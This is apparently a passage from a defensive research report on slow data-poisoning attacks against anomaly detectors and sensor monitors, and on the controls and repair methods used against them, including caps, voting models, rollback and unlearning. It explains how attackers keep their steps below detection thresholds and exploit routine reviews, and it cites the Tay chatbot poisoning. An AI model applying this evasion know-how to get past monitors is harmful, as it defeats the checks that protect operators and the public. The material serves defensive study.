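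Veracity, the third defence, relied on checks by other computers instead of statistics. Seven computers checked each reported position against the delay they measured, and the report passed if at least four of them found an error below 40%. A second check, with seven randomly chosen computers, rejected any update that changed the average error by more than 20%. The attackers moved in steps small enough that no report failed either check. The checking computers also judged each report from their own positions on the map, which the attack was moving too. With 15% attackers, the two groups ended up three times as far apart by the same measure and were still separating when the experiment ended.

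Chan-Tin and colleagues conclude that outlier detection can't secure such systems. Their conclusion is convincing for filters that check each report against the latest state of the map, but none of the three compared the map with a trusted earlier version.

### Training a detector on known attacks

Becker and colleagues responded in 2011 with a detector that checks whether errors across the network are developing as they do during an attack, rather than whether a report is unusual. They ran both normal operation and known attacks, then trained the detector on the labelled intervals.

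The detector calculates seven numbers from eₜ, the median of the errors that the computers estimate for their own positions at time t. The first is eₜ itself. The next four are the changes in eₜ over the last one, two, three and four time steps, which can reveal a trend too slow to notice in one step. The sixth is the change in the rate of change, and the seventh is the absolute value of the sixth. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on these numbers, then classifies the interval.

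In simulations with 1,740 computers, the trees detected 98% to 99% of the frog-boiling intervals and wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of the normal ones. On PlanetLab, with 500 computers, they detected 96% to 98% and wrongly flagged 3% to 5%. Support vector machines, another common type of classifier, did much worse in the simulations.

The detector needs enough examples of normal operation. Becker and colleagues also tested sequences of different attacks, each 200 intervals long, with varying amounts of attack-free time. The table shows the false-alarm rates of C4.5, one of their two decision-tree methods.

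| Attack-free intervals out of 200 | False alarms in simulation | False alarms on PlanetLab |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 33% to 42% | 52% to 65% |
| 45 to 55 | 2% to 5% | 22% to 31% |
| 100 | 2% | 5% to 12% |

In one of the best results, the trees still recognised about 98% of the attack intervals when the attackers moved a thousand times more slowly. This is a reason for doubt, because such an attack should barely have affected the map. The researchers had split the intervals into training and test data at random, so many test intervals came just before or after a training interval in the same run. In the single-attack tests, the attack also always filled the last 70% of the run. The trees could therefore have learned to recognise the later part of that run rather than the attack. Testing them on a completely separate run would have shown which they had learned.

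The detector was also trained and tested on the same kinds of attack. An attacker who knew that all seven numbers came from a median could try to keep that median steady. The attack on the Kalman filter had left a very similar median unchanged. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the attackers. Becker and colleagues suggest suspending updates, or accepting them only from trusted computers, while someone finds the source.

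### Poisoning a monitor of many measurements

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a detector in *Antidote* (2009) that uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), by several of the same researchers, describes the detector's use on Abilene, an American backbone network. The detector took 54 measurements of traffic volume at a time, one for each link. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions, the principal components, describe nearly all the normal variation.

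For each new set of measurements y, the detector removes the part that the components can reproduce and calculates the size of what is left:

r = ‖(I − PPᵀ)(y − m)‖

where m is the average, the columns of P are the principal components, and I is the identity matrix. It raises an alarm if r exceeds a threshold. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, increases the volume on some links without the usual increase on the others, so it normally leaves a large remainder.

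An example with two links shows how poisoning weakens this test. If their volumes always rise and fall by the same amount, the principal component points in the direction (1, 1), and a flood of size s on the second link alone leaves a remainder of 0.71s. If an attacker has been adding irregular extra traffic to the second link, with a variance 1.5 times that of the normal traffic, the principal component turns towards that link and becomes (1, 2). The same flood then leaves a remainder of only 0.45s. If the threshold stays the same, the attacker can send a flood 58% larger before it raises an alarm.

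On the Abilene data, the original detector missed 3.67% of the simulated floods. After an attacker increased the average traffic on the links by 10% during one week of training, it missed 28%. This attacker knew only the current volume on the link where the extra traffic entered the network. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew nothing about the traffic, and one who knew the present and future volume on every link, which is impossible in practice but shows the most the method could achieve.

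In a longer version of the attack, the operators retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the detector had flagged. The attacker began with a little extra traffic and increased it by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. At 15%, the extra traffic doubles in five weeks, and at 1% it takes about 70. The two faster schedules made the detector miss significantly more floods within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that spreading the attack out this way greatly reduces the extra traffic needed and takes only moderately longer.

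### ANTIDOTE

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, looks for the main directions in the data, as ordinary PCA does, but uses a measure of variation that a few extreme values hardly affect. Ordinary PCA uses the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, the middle value when the distances from the median are put in order. For the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the last number to 20 raises the variance to about 68 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold differently, because the method usually used with PCA would have flagged too much normal traffic.

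Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared how many floods PCA and ANTIDOTE caught for a given rate of false alarms, over a range of thresholds. On clean data, the two detectors performed about equally well. After poisoning with 10% extra traffic, PCA performed much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. Even before poisoning, floods between Chicago and Los Angeles were easy to hide from PCA because traffic on that route matched its components so closely. ANTIDOTE removed this weakness, but both detectors were still moderately vulnerable on one route in Washington.

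This is good evidence that a more robust statistic can help, and the protection reduces accuracy only slightly in normal use. Becker and colleagues object that ANTIDOTE needs relatively heavy computation and several measurements at once, so it didn't suit their single series of errors. It would better suit a factory with dozens of linked sensors.

A median resists poisoning only while most of the values are genuine. Someone who adds traffic in more than half of the time slots can move it, and so can a transmitter that falsifies most of the reports from one place. Nelson's tests used the same three kinds of extra traffic against both detectors. An attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE might spread the extra traffic more evenly, and would probably do more damage than the attacks in those tests.

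### Adding up small deviations

Slow poisoning leaves a pattern that a threshold on single readings ignores, because the small deviations keep pointing in the same direction. A cumulative-sum test adds them up:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − b − k)

Here xₜ is the new reading, b is the baseline, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The test raises an alarm when the total S exceeds a limit h. A second total can track deviations in the other direction.

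The phone monitor from earlier could use this test with an allowance of 5 and a limit of 100. In the original attack, every false count was 30 above the current baseline, so each would add 25 to the total and the fifth would trigger an alarm, well before the 40 counts the attack needed. But an attacker who knows the allowance can report counts exactly 5 above the baseline. The total then stays at zero while the baseline rises by half a phone an hour, and after 240 hours the monitor accepts a count of 250. The test makes the attack six times slower but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker's counts still raise the baseline.

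With b fixed at its original value of 100, the same test eventually raises an alarm if counts stay above 105, so the attacker can't hold the baseline above 105 for long. This is true even if the attacker knows the allowance and the limit, as long as the reference is clean and the attacker can't change it.

Real growth also triggers the alarm. If a new office opens and the true count settles at 120, the total exceeds 100 in the seventh hour. An ordinary busy day with ten hours at 120 would also trigger it. An allowance of 20 would stop these alarms, but it would also let an attacker hold the baseline at 120 indefinitely. Comparing each hour with the same hour in a trusted week would remove much of the daily variation, so the allowance could be smaller.

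A fixed reference also goes out of date, as happened with the detector trained on Kravchik and colleagues' older plant data. One compromise is to compare the current baseline with a saved one and limit how far the current one may move in a month. With a limit of ten phones, it would take an attacker a year to move the baseline by 120, but the monitor would also take a year to adjust to a real increase of that size unless somebody approved a new baseline sooner.

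Becker and colleagues remark that methods for finding change points can easily detect an attacker who uses the same attack throughout, but they don't test this claim. It is plausible if the attacker starts abruptly or doesn't adapt to the detection method.

### When the attacker imitates drift

Some systems have a separate drift detector, which decides when the data have changed enough to justify a new model. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), Korycki and Krawczyk point out that attackers can target this detector too. By injecting false data while the real data are stable, an attacker can make the system adapt when it shouldn't. False data can also slow adaptation during a real change, even when true examples far outnumber false ones.

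They distinguish these attacks from noise, which has no malicious party behind it, and divide them into two groups. In the first, the attacker inserts individual false examples, which can hinder or exaggerate the system's adaptation. In the second, the attacker introduces a false concept, meaning a consistent pattern that looks like a new state of the world, which can misdirect the adaptation or cancel it out.

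The phone monitor shows why a simple drift detector can be dangerous. After the attack in the earlier example, its baseline was stuck at 220 and it rejected every true count of 100. An engineer might add a rule that treats 20 similar alarms in a row as ordinary change and restarts the monitor from the new readings. The monitor would then recover within a day of the attack. But an attacker could report 250 for 20 hours and get a baseline of 250, in half the time the gradual attack took. The alarms during those 20 hours would be the only protection, and under the new rule the monitor would take them as a sign of ordinary change.

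To ignore hostile drift, a detector needs a way to tell it from real change. It can discount isolated outliers because noise tends to be scattered, but a well-planned attack is consistent and may look more orderly than real change. Independent measurements are more useful. If more phones appear because an office has opened, the number of wi-fi access points and electricity use should rise too.

### Testing each example before learning from it

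A data filter can also judge an example by its effect on the model. Huang and colleagues designed one for spam filters, called Reject On Negative Impact. The defender trains one model without the new example and another with it, then tests both on messages whose correct labels are known. If the example makes the results substantially worse, the defender permanently excludes it.

Rubinstein reports in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* that a spam filter wrongly blocked 40% of legitimate mail when just 1% of its training messages were attack emails full of ordinary words. The Reject On Negative Impact defense caught every one of these emails. It slightly reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly, from 98% to 95%, but raised the share for spam from 80% to 87%.

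The method worked so well because each attack email did a lot of damage on its own, whereas a single reading in a boiling-frog attack may do almost none. Pang and colleagues' accumulative attack also keeps most of the damage hidden until one final update. Testing a whole week's readings together would reveal more than testing them one at a time, but only if the test data include something like the input the attacker plans to use. Sensor feeds rarely come with correct labels, so somebody would have to collect the test data separately and keep them up to date.

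### Attackers who know the defence

The failures of the three coordinate filters are strong evidence, because Chan-Tin and colleagues chose steps to fit each one. For Veracity, they had the source code and used simulations to find a suitable step. A real attacker might need longer to find a step that works, but if anyone can join the system, the attacker can practice on a private copy.

The successes are weaker evidence. Becker and colleagues tested their trees on the same attacks they had used to train them, and Nelson tested ANTIDOTE with the attacks already used on PCA. The emails that Reject On Negative Impact caught were not designed to look harmless to it. The paired neural-network detectors were tested on false samples chosen to get past both, but only with artificial signals.

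Some rules for updating a detector mathematically limit how fast its baseline can shift, for example by keeping all past data or capping monthly drift. These limits are more dependable than measured detection rates because they hold even against an attacker who knows about them. But they slow poisoning and ordinary change equally. An operator who can't wait for the cap to let a real change through needs evidence from outside the feed, such as a site visit or a sensor the attacker can't reach.

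## Which retraining controls limit the damage, and how is a poisoned system repaired?

An operator who can't recognise false readings can still decide when the system learns from new data, how much each source counts and how far the baseline may move. These controls limit what an attacker gains from readings that pass every filter. Repairing a poisoned system depends mostly on whether the operator has kept the raw readings, earlier versions of the model, and a record of which readings each version learned from.

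### Holding new data

The simplest control is to delay training. The system uses each reading immediately but learns from it only after a day or a week. If the operator discovers spoofing in the meantime, they can remove the affected readings before the model trains on them.

NIST lists three attacks on systems that kept learning after their release. In 2016, Microsoft's Tay chatbot learned from Twitter users in real time. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Attackers also sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted ransomware variants to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make the service misclassify that ransomware family. None of these attacks used radio signals, but all relied on the operators continuing to update their models.

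A delay also slows a boiling-frog attack, because each step works only after the system has learned from the previous one. The attacker in the phone-monitor example needed 40 hourly readings to get the monitor to accept a count of 250. If the monitor learned from each reading 24 hours late, the same attack would take just over six days.

An attacker who knows when a system retrains can supply false data just beforehand. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes this problem at Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. Someone who inserts false text shortly before a copy is made leaves editors no time to remove it. One analysis estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. NSA recommends copying the pages in random order,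 or freezing edits long enough for people to review them. It acknowledges that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

A hold does little unless it lasts until someone discovers the attack, and it makes the baseline less current. If the true phone count grows by 5 a week, a one-week hold leaves the baseline about 5 too low.

### Limits per source and per place

A service can also limit how much one device contributes. In the earlier example of a city square, there were 100 genuine reports an hour and 150 false ones, so the attacker's share was 60%. If the genuine reports came from 100 phones and the false ones from five, counting only one report per phone would reduce that share to under 5%. But the limit would not help against 150 Sybil devices, or against a transmitter that made every real phone in the square report a false position.

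For data collected from the web, NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources. A developer might trust an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many of them. A location service could require reports from many accounts over several weeks. The required number must be high enough to stop small attacks, since Zhu and colleagues created false entries with three phones. The influence limit that Luo and colleagues tested on pooled radio sensors goes further by restricting groups of sensors as well as single ones.

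Limiting how many reports a service accepts from each place slows an attacker down. If the service accepted at most 20 reports a day from a quiet spot, someone with many Sybil devices would need at least 50 days to fill a window of 1,000 reports, instead of an afternoon. However, if the service chose those 20 at random, an attacker who sent 1,000 reports a day would crowd out nearly all the honest ones. The service therefore also needs to limit how many reports it accepts from each source.

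Both limits discard useful data. A delivery driver who passes the same access points every hour is a good source, but the service would count the driver's phone only once. A new shopping centre would also take longer to appear correctly on the map.

### Robust averaging

The service can then combine the remaining reports with a median instead of a mean. If seven receivers each count 100 phones in an hour and three each report 130, the mean is 109 but the median is 100. As with ANTIDOTE, the median protects the baseline only while most reports are genuine.

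Taking the median also discards accurate readings when only a minority of receivers report them. The three receivers that report 130 might be next to a new entrance, where the crowd has grown. A separate baseline for each receiver would solve that problem, but each baseline would then have fewer independent readings to correct a false one.

In one related training method that NIST describes, the defender trains several models on different parts of the data and uses their votes to flag examples that look abnormal. Another uses a trimmed loss, which leaves out the examples that the model fits worst. Trimming would probably do little against the attacks on water-plant detectors, because the attacker chose false readings that the network already reproduced quite well. NIST also warns that in federated learning, attackers have got past robust rules for combining updates by designing their own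 updates to satisfy those rules.

### Testing a batch on trusted data

Before accepting an update, the operator can check how it affects the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues introduced one such check, Reject On Negative Impact, described earlier for spam filters, in a small preliminary test. They repeated the test five times, each time with 20 training emails and 50 test emails from the filter's initial data.

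Each attack email stuffed with ordinary words reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a limit between the two figures separated all the attack emails from the ordinary spam.

The same method failed against a more selective attack, in which the attacker tries to make the filter block one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words the bid is likely to use. In one test with 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of each target's words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets. Reject On Negative Impact couldn't distinguish the attack emails from ordinary spam because the emails it tested the filter on didn't include the future bid.

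A sensor system has the same weakness if the operator tests it only on normal readings. But the operator of a water plant knows some of the events that must raise an alarm, such as a low reading from the level sensor in a full tank. Engineers could simulate these events and reject any retrained detector that misses one.

Recording how far each test input exceeds the alarm threshold can also reveal an attack sooner than recording only whether the input raises an alarm. In the phone monitor, a test count of 250 starts 120 above the highest acceptable count. The attack reduces that margin by 3 an hour, so the change is visible from the start, while a pass-or-fail test shows nothing for 39 hours. Real growth also reduces the margin, so a person still has to find out why it is shrinking.

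### A cap on total movement

None of these controls stops a patient attacker from moving the baseline a long way, but a cap on its total movement does. Suppose somebody has approved the phone monitor's baseline of 100, and the monitor can move it by at most 20 without further approval. The baseline can't exceed 120, so the highest false reading that the monitor accepts is 150. An attacker can get the baseline to 120 in seven hours, but a count of 250 will still raise an alarm however long the attack continues.

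This cap also lets the monitor recover on its own once the attack stops. True counts of 100 are within the alarm threshold of 30 when the baseline is 120, so the monitor accepts them and the baseline falls. The same cap would be too loose at the site where true counts alternate between 80 and 120. Once the baseline passed 110, the monitor would reject the counts of 80, and the accepted counts of 120 would hold the baseline at the cap. That site needs a cap of 10, the alarm threshold of 30 minus the normal variation of 20.

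Real growth also uses up the allowance. If the true count rises by 5 a week, the baseline reaches 120 in four weeks, so somebody has to review it at least every four weeks. Without a review, the baseline stays at 120 while the count keeps growing, and after ten weeks every true count raises an alarm.

The review is the weak point. The table shows what happens if reviewers approve whatever baseline they find at the end of each four-week period.

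| Period | Approved baseline | Highest baseline | Highest reading accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| 2 | 120 | 140 | 170 |
| 3 | 140 | 160 | 190 |
| 4 | 160 | 180 | 210 |
| 5 | 180 | 200 | 230 |
| 6 | 200 | 220 | 250 |

In the sixth period, the baseline reaches 220 and a count of 250 is accepted. With the cap, the attack takes more than 20 weeks instead of 40 hours, but it still succeeds because of five routine approvals.

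### What a reviewer needs to see

The attacker can avoid sudden jumps to the cap, which would look odd on a graph. Counts that average 0.3 phones above the current baseline raise it by 5 a week, the same rate as the real growth in the example. A reviewer who sees only the monitor's own history cannot tell the attack from real growth, and may even find the steady rise reassuring.

The reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the feed. Somebody could count the people at the site, or check whether ticket sales and electricity use have also risen. For a water tank, an engineer could read a mechanical gauge that isn't connected to the network. For a wi-fi map, a survey vehicle could visit the street. A second set of phone reports would be much weaker evidence, because the same transmitter or Sybil devices could have falsified both sets.

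This kind of review is practical for a plant with a few dozen important sensors, but hardly possible for a map with millions of access points. If one place out of 10,000 were poisoned, checking 100 at random would give only a 1% chance of finding it. The operator would do better to check entries based on few independent devices and places where an error would be dangerous.

### Saved versions that vote

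Operators keep earlier versions of a model mainly so that they can return to one, but those versions can also limit an attack while it is happening. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, give a guarantee that depends on when the false data arrive instead of how much there is. They measure an attack in two ways:

earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

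Here t_first and t_last are the times of the first and last false examples, and t_end is when data collection for the model ends. If an attacker is active from March to May and collection ends in December, the duration is three months and the earliness is ten months.

In this defence, the operator trains a new model every month on the latest n months of data, and the k most recent models vote on each input. An attack that lasts τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 models. Suppose that each of 24 models learns from a single month of data, and that all 24 would agree without an attack. The attacker has to corrupt at least 12 of them to change the result, so no attack of 11 months or less can succeed, however many false examples the attacker sends. If each model learns from three months of data, the guarantee covers attacks of up to nine months.

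The models don't always agree, so real guarantees are shorter. Wang and Feizi calculated them for 91,329 HuffPost headlines, which the models sorted into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of the headlines had a guarantee against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Voting reduced accuracy only slightly, but even the best single model was only 54% accurate. They calculated the guarantees from the votes on clean data, without running an attack.

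The operator trains only one new model a month, so the extra training adds little computation. The main drawback is slower adaptation. If the phone count really rose to 250, a vote among 24 monthly baselines would classify the new level as abnormal for about a year.

The headline data also show that it is hard to choose one schedule for everything. Training a single model on a year of data instead of a month reduced its accuracy on world news from 59% to 26%, but raised its accuracy on travel from 52% to 62%. Sensors in one plant could well differ as much.

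Wang and Feizi assume that the attacker can't set the time recorded for an example. A server can meet this assumption by recording when each report arrives. It shouldn't rely on the phone's own time, since spoofed satellite signals can change that too.

The guarantee also holds only if each month's data is independent of earlier attacks. Many sensor systems don't meet this condition, because they use the current detector to select the readings that train the next one. A detector poisoned in March could reject true readings in June, after the attacker had left. To keep the guarantee, the operator would have to screen new data with a fixed rule or with a detector known to be clean.

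### Dating the first false reading

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, notes that poisoned data may already have affected a model by the time anyone identifies the attack. In that case, the latest saved version is no safer than the current one. The operator has to work out when the false data began arriving, and cannot rely on the date the system first failed.

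In the phone monitor without a cap, the version saved after 40 hours accepts a count of 250 and the version from hour 39 rejects it. An engineer who tested the saved versions with that count might mistake the hour 39 version for a safe one, but its baseline is 217, and one more reading from the attacker would make it accept 250. The version from hour 20 has a baseline of 160, so it would reject true counts of 100 and never recover. The version from hour 10 has a baseline of 130, so it would accept those counts and correct itself, but it also contains false data.

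A better way to date the start of the poisoning is to compare the stored feed with an independent record and find when they began to disagree. If electricity use at the site stayed level while the phone count rose, the poisoning probably began when the count started rising. The operator can also check when the suspicious devices first reported, or when nearby pilots and ship crews began to notice false satellite positions. The safest version to restore is the last one saved before the earliest plausible start date. In a slow attack that date may be months back, so an operator who keeps only the last few versions may have no clean one left.

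Models that each learn from one month of data can narrow down when an attack began. Wang and Feizi point out that their calculation also works on data that may already be poisoned. Suppose 20 of 24 monthly models accept a suspicious reading. If an attack produced that majority, it must have changed at least eight votes, so it began at least eight months ago. The calculation doesn't show whether there was an attack.

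NIST also describes poison forensics, which traces a known failure back to the training examples responsible. It can help only after somebody notices a failure the attack caused, and only if the operator still has the training data.

### Rolling back or retraining

Rollback is quick and usually the right first step while an attack is still causing harm. The operator also has to stop the restored version from learning, or it will learn from the same false signals again. If the restored version is recent and conditions have hardly changed, the system may need no further repair.

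The older the clean version is, the more real change it has missed. If it has become useless, like the detector that Kravchik and colleagues trained on older plant data, the operator needs to train a new model on data collected before the attack, newly checked data, or both. For the phone monitor, somebody could count the phones by hand for a day and set the baseline to the average. A neural-network detector needs far more checked data. The normal part of the SWaT recordings covers seven days of 51 signals, and engineers would have to check a similar period against instruments that the attacker couldn't reach.

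Retraining on the old data works only if the operator has found all the false examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that any left in the data can restore the fault in the new model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) uses γ for the fraction of false examples that the defender has identified. If an attacker planted 1,000 false readings and the operator found 900, γ is 0.9 and the new model still learns from the other 100.

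Those 100 could be enough, because in the easiest attacks on the SWaT detector, one or two stretches of false readings hid the planned attack. If the operator is unsure which readings from a period are false, it is safer to leave out the whole period, or at least everything from the affected sensors. This loses some genuine data, but probably not much for a plant that runs the same cycle every day.

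The operator should also find out what else used the poisoned system. NSA warns that a model can inherit damage from another model trained on compromised data. Similarly, an app that copied a wi-fi map's false entries into its own database will keep them after the map's owner corrects the map.

### Can a model forget the false data?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining the whole model. Privacy law prompted much of the research, since people in the EU can ask a company to erase their data. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the ideal result is a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without those examples.

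One method runs the ordinary learning rule in reverse. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies it to models that summarise text:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The sum covers a small group of examples the defender has identified as poisoned, and α is the step size. Ordinary training subtracts this term to reduce the model's error. Adding it increases the error on the poisoned examples, so the model becomes worse at reproducing them.

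Too many such steps would damage everything else the model has learned, so the method tests the model on 500 clean examples after every ten steps. If the score has fallen below 95% of its original value, the method restores the previous version. With about 1,000 poisoned examples, the process took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and had almost no effect on the quality of normal summaries.

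Other tests have been less encouraging. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on image classifiers whose owners already knew which examples were poisoned. Even then, the results varied considerably with the type of attack and its setting. One method could no longer preserve the classifier's accuracy when the number of wrongly labelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

Repair is harder when the owner has found only some of the poisoned examples, a problem that *Delta-Influence* says Pawelczyk and colleagues highlighted in 2024. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for this case. It tries to remove the fault using only the known examples, and its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. It has an advantage over retraining, which puts the undiscovered examples back into the model. But their work concerns triggers, which are features that an attacker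 plants to cause a particular error. A slowly shifted baseline has no such feature, so the result may not apply to sensor feeds.

Another difficulty with systems that learn in sequence, such as the phone monitor, is that one false reading can let others through. The attacker's first false count, 130, raised the baseline by 3. Forty hours later, only about a twentieth of a phone remains of that direct effect, so subtracting it would barely change the baseline. The indirect effect is much larger, because the first count allowed the next false count, 133, to pass, which allowed the one after that, and so on. If the operator deleted the first count and reran the monitor on the stored readings, the monitor would reject all the later false counts and the baseline would stay at 100.

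Rerunning the history works so well here because the attacker always reported the highest count that would pass. An attacker who left some margin would lose less from one deletion. Even so, for a small model with a complete log, rerunning takes little compute and is more reliable than approximate unlearning.

An attacker may also target the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to make deletion take more time and computing power, then ask the company to delete it. The data doesn't have to make the model less accurate. A location service that used unlearning to answer privacy requests could face the same attack.

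### The official guidance

The US cybersecurity agency CISA announced the NSA guidance in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and addressed it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. These organisations run many of the sensor systems at risk.

The NSA advises operators to verify data whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and to clean the training data before every process that adjusts the model's parameters. It also recommends combining several distinct models, monitoring inputs and outputs, and keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed. If the database fails its certificate check before training, the operator should abort training and audit the data.

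Such a record would be very useful for dating an attack and rerunning a model's history. But it can't show that a reading was true when it arrived, because the server would sign and store a spoofed position like any other.

Two pieces of NSA's advice work poorly against slow poisoning. NSA says gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may be true of most attacks, but an operator who relied on it would dismiss a boiling-frog attack as drift. NSA also says organisations should not store suspicious data. Keeping such data out of the training database is sensible, but deleting it would destroy evidence that investigators need. A separate store that cannot be used for training would protect the models and preserve the evidence.

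The guidance is much more detailed on keeping bad data out than on repairing a model that has learned from it. For instance, it suggests adding genuine data to outnumber the false examples, but notes that this doesn't help once the model is trained.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences describes options more than it prescribes them. It says that standard performance measures usually reveal attacks that make a model worse in general, but it calls attacks on a few chosen inputs "notoriously challenging to defend against". For these targeted attacks it suggests access controls, data cleaning and records of where the data came from. It also mentions differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the model. This can reduce accuracy, and it protects best against an attacker with few examples, whereas someone with a transmitter or a thousand Sybil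 devices can supply many.
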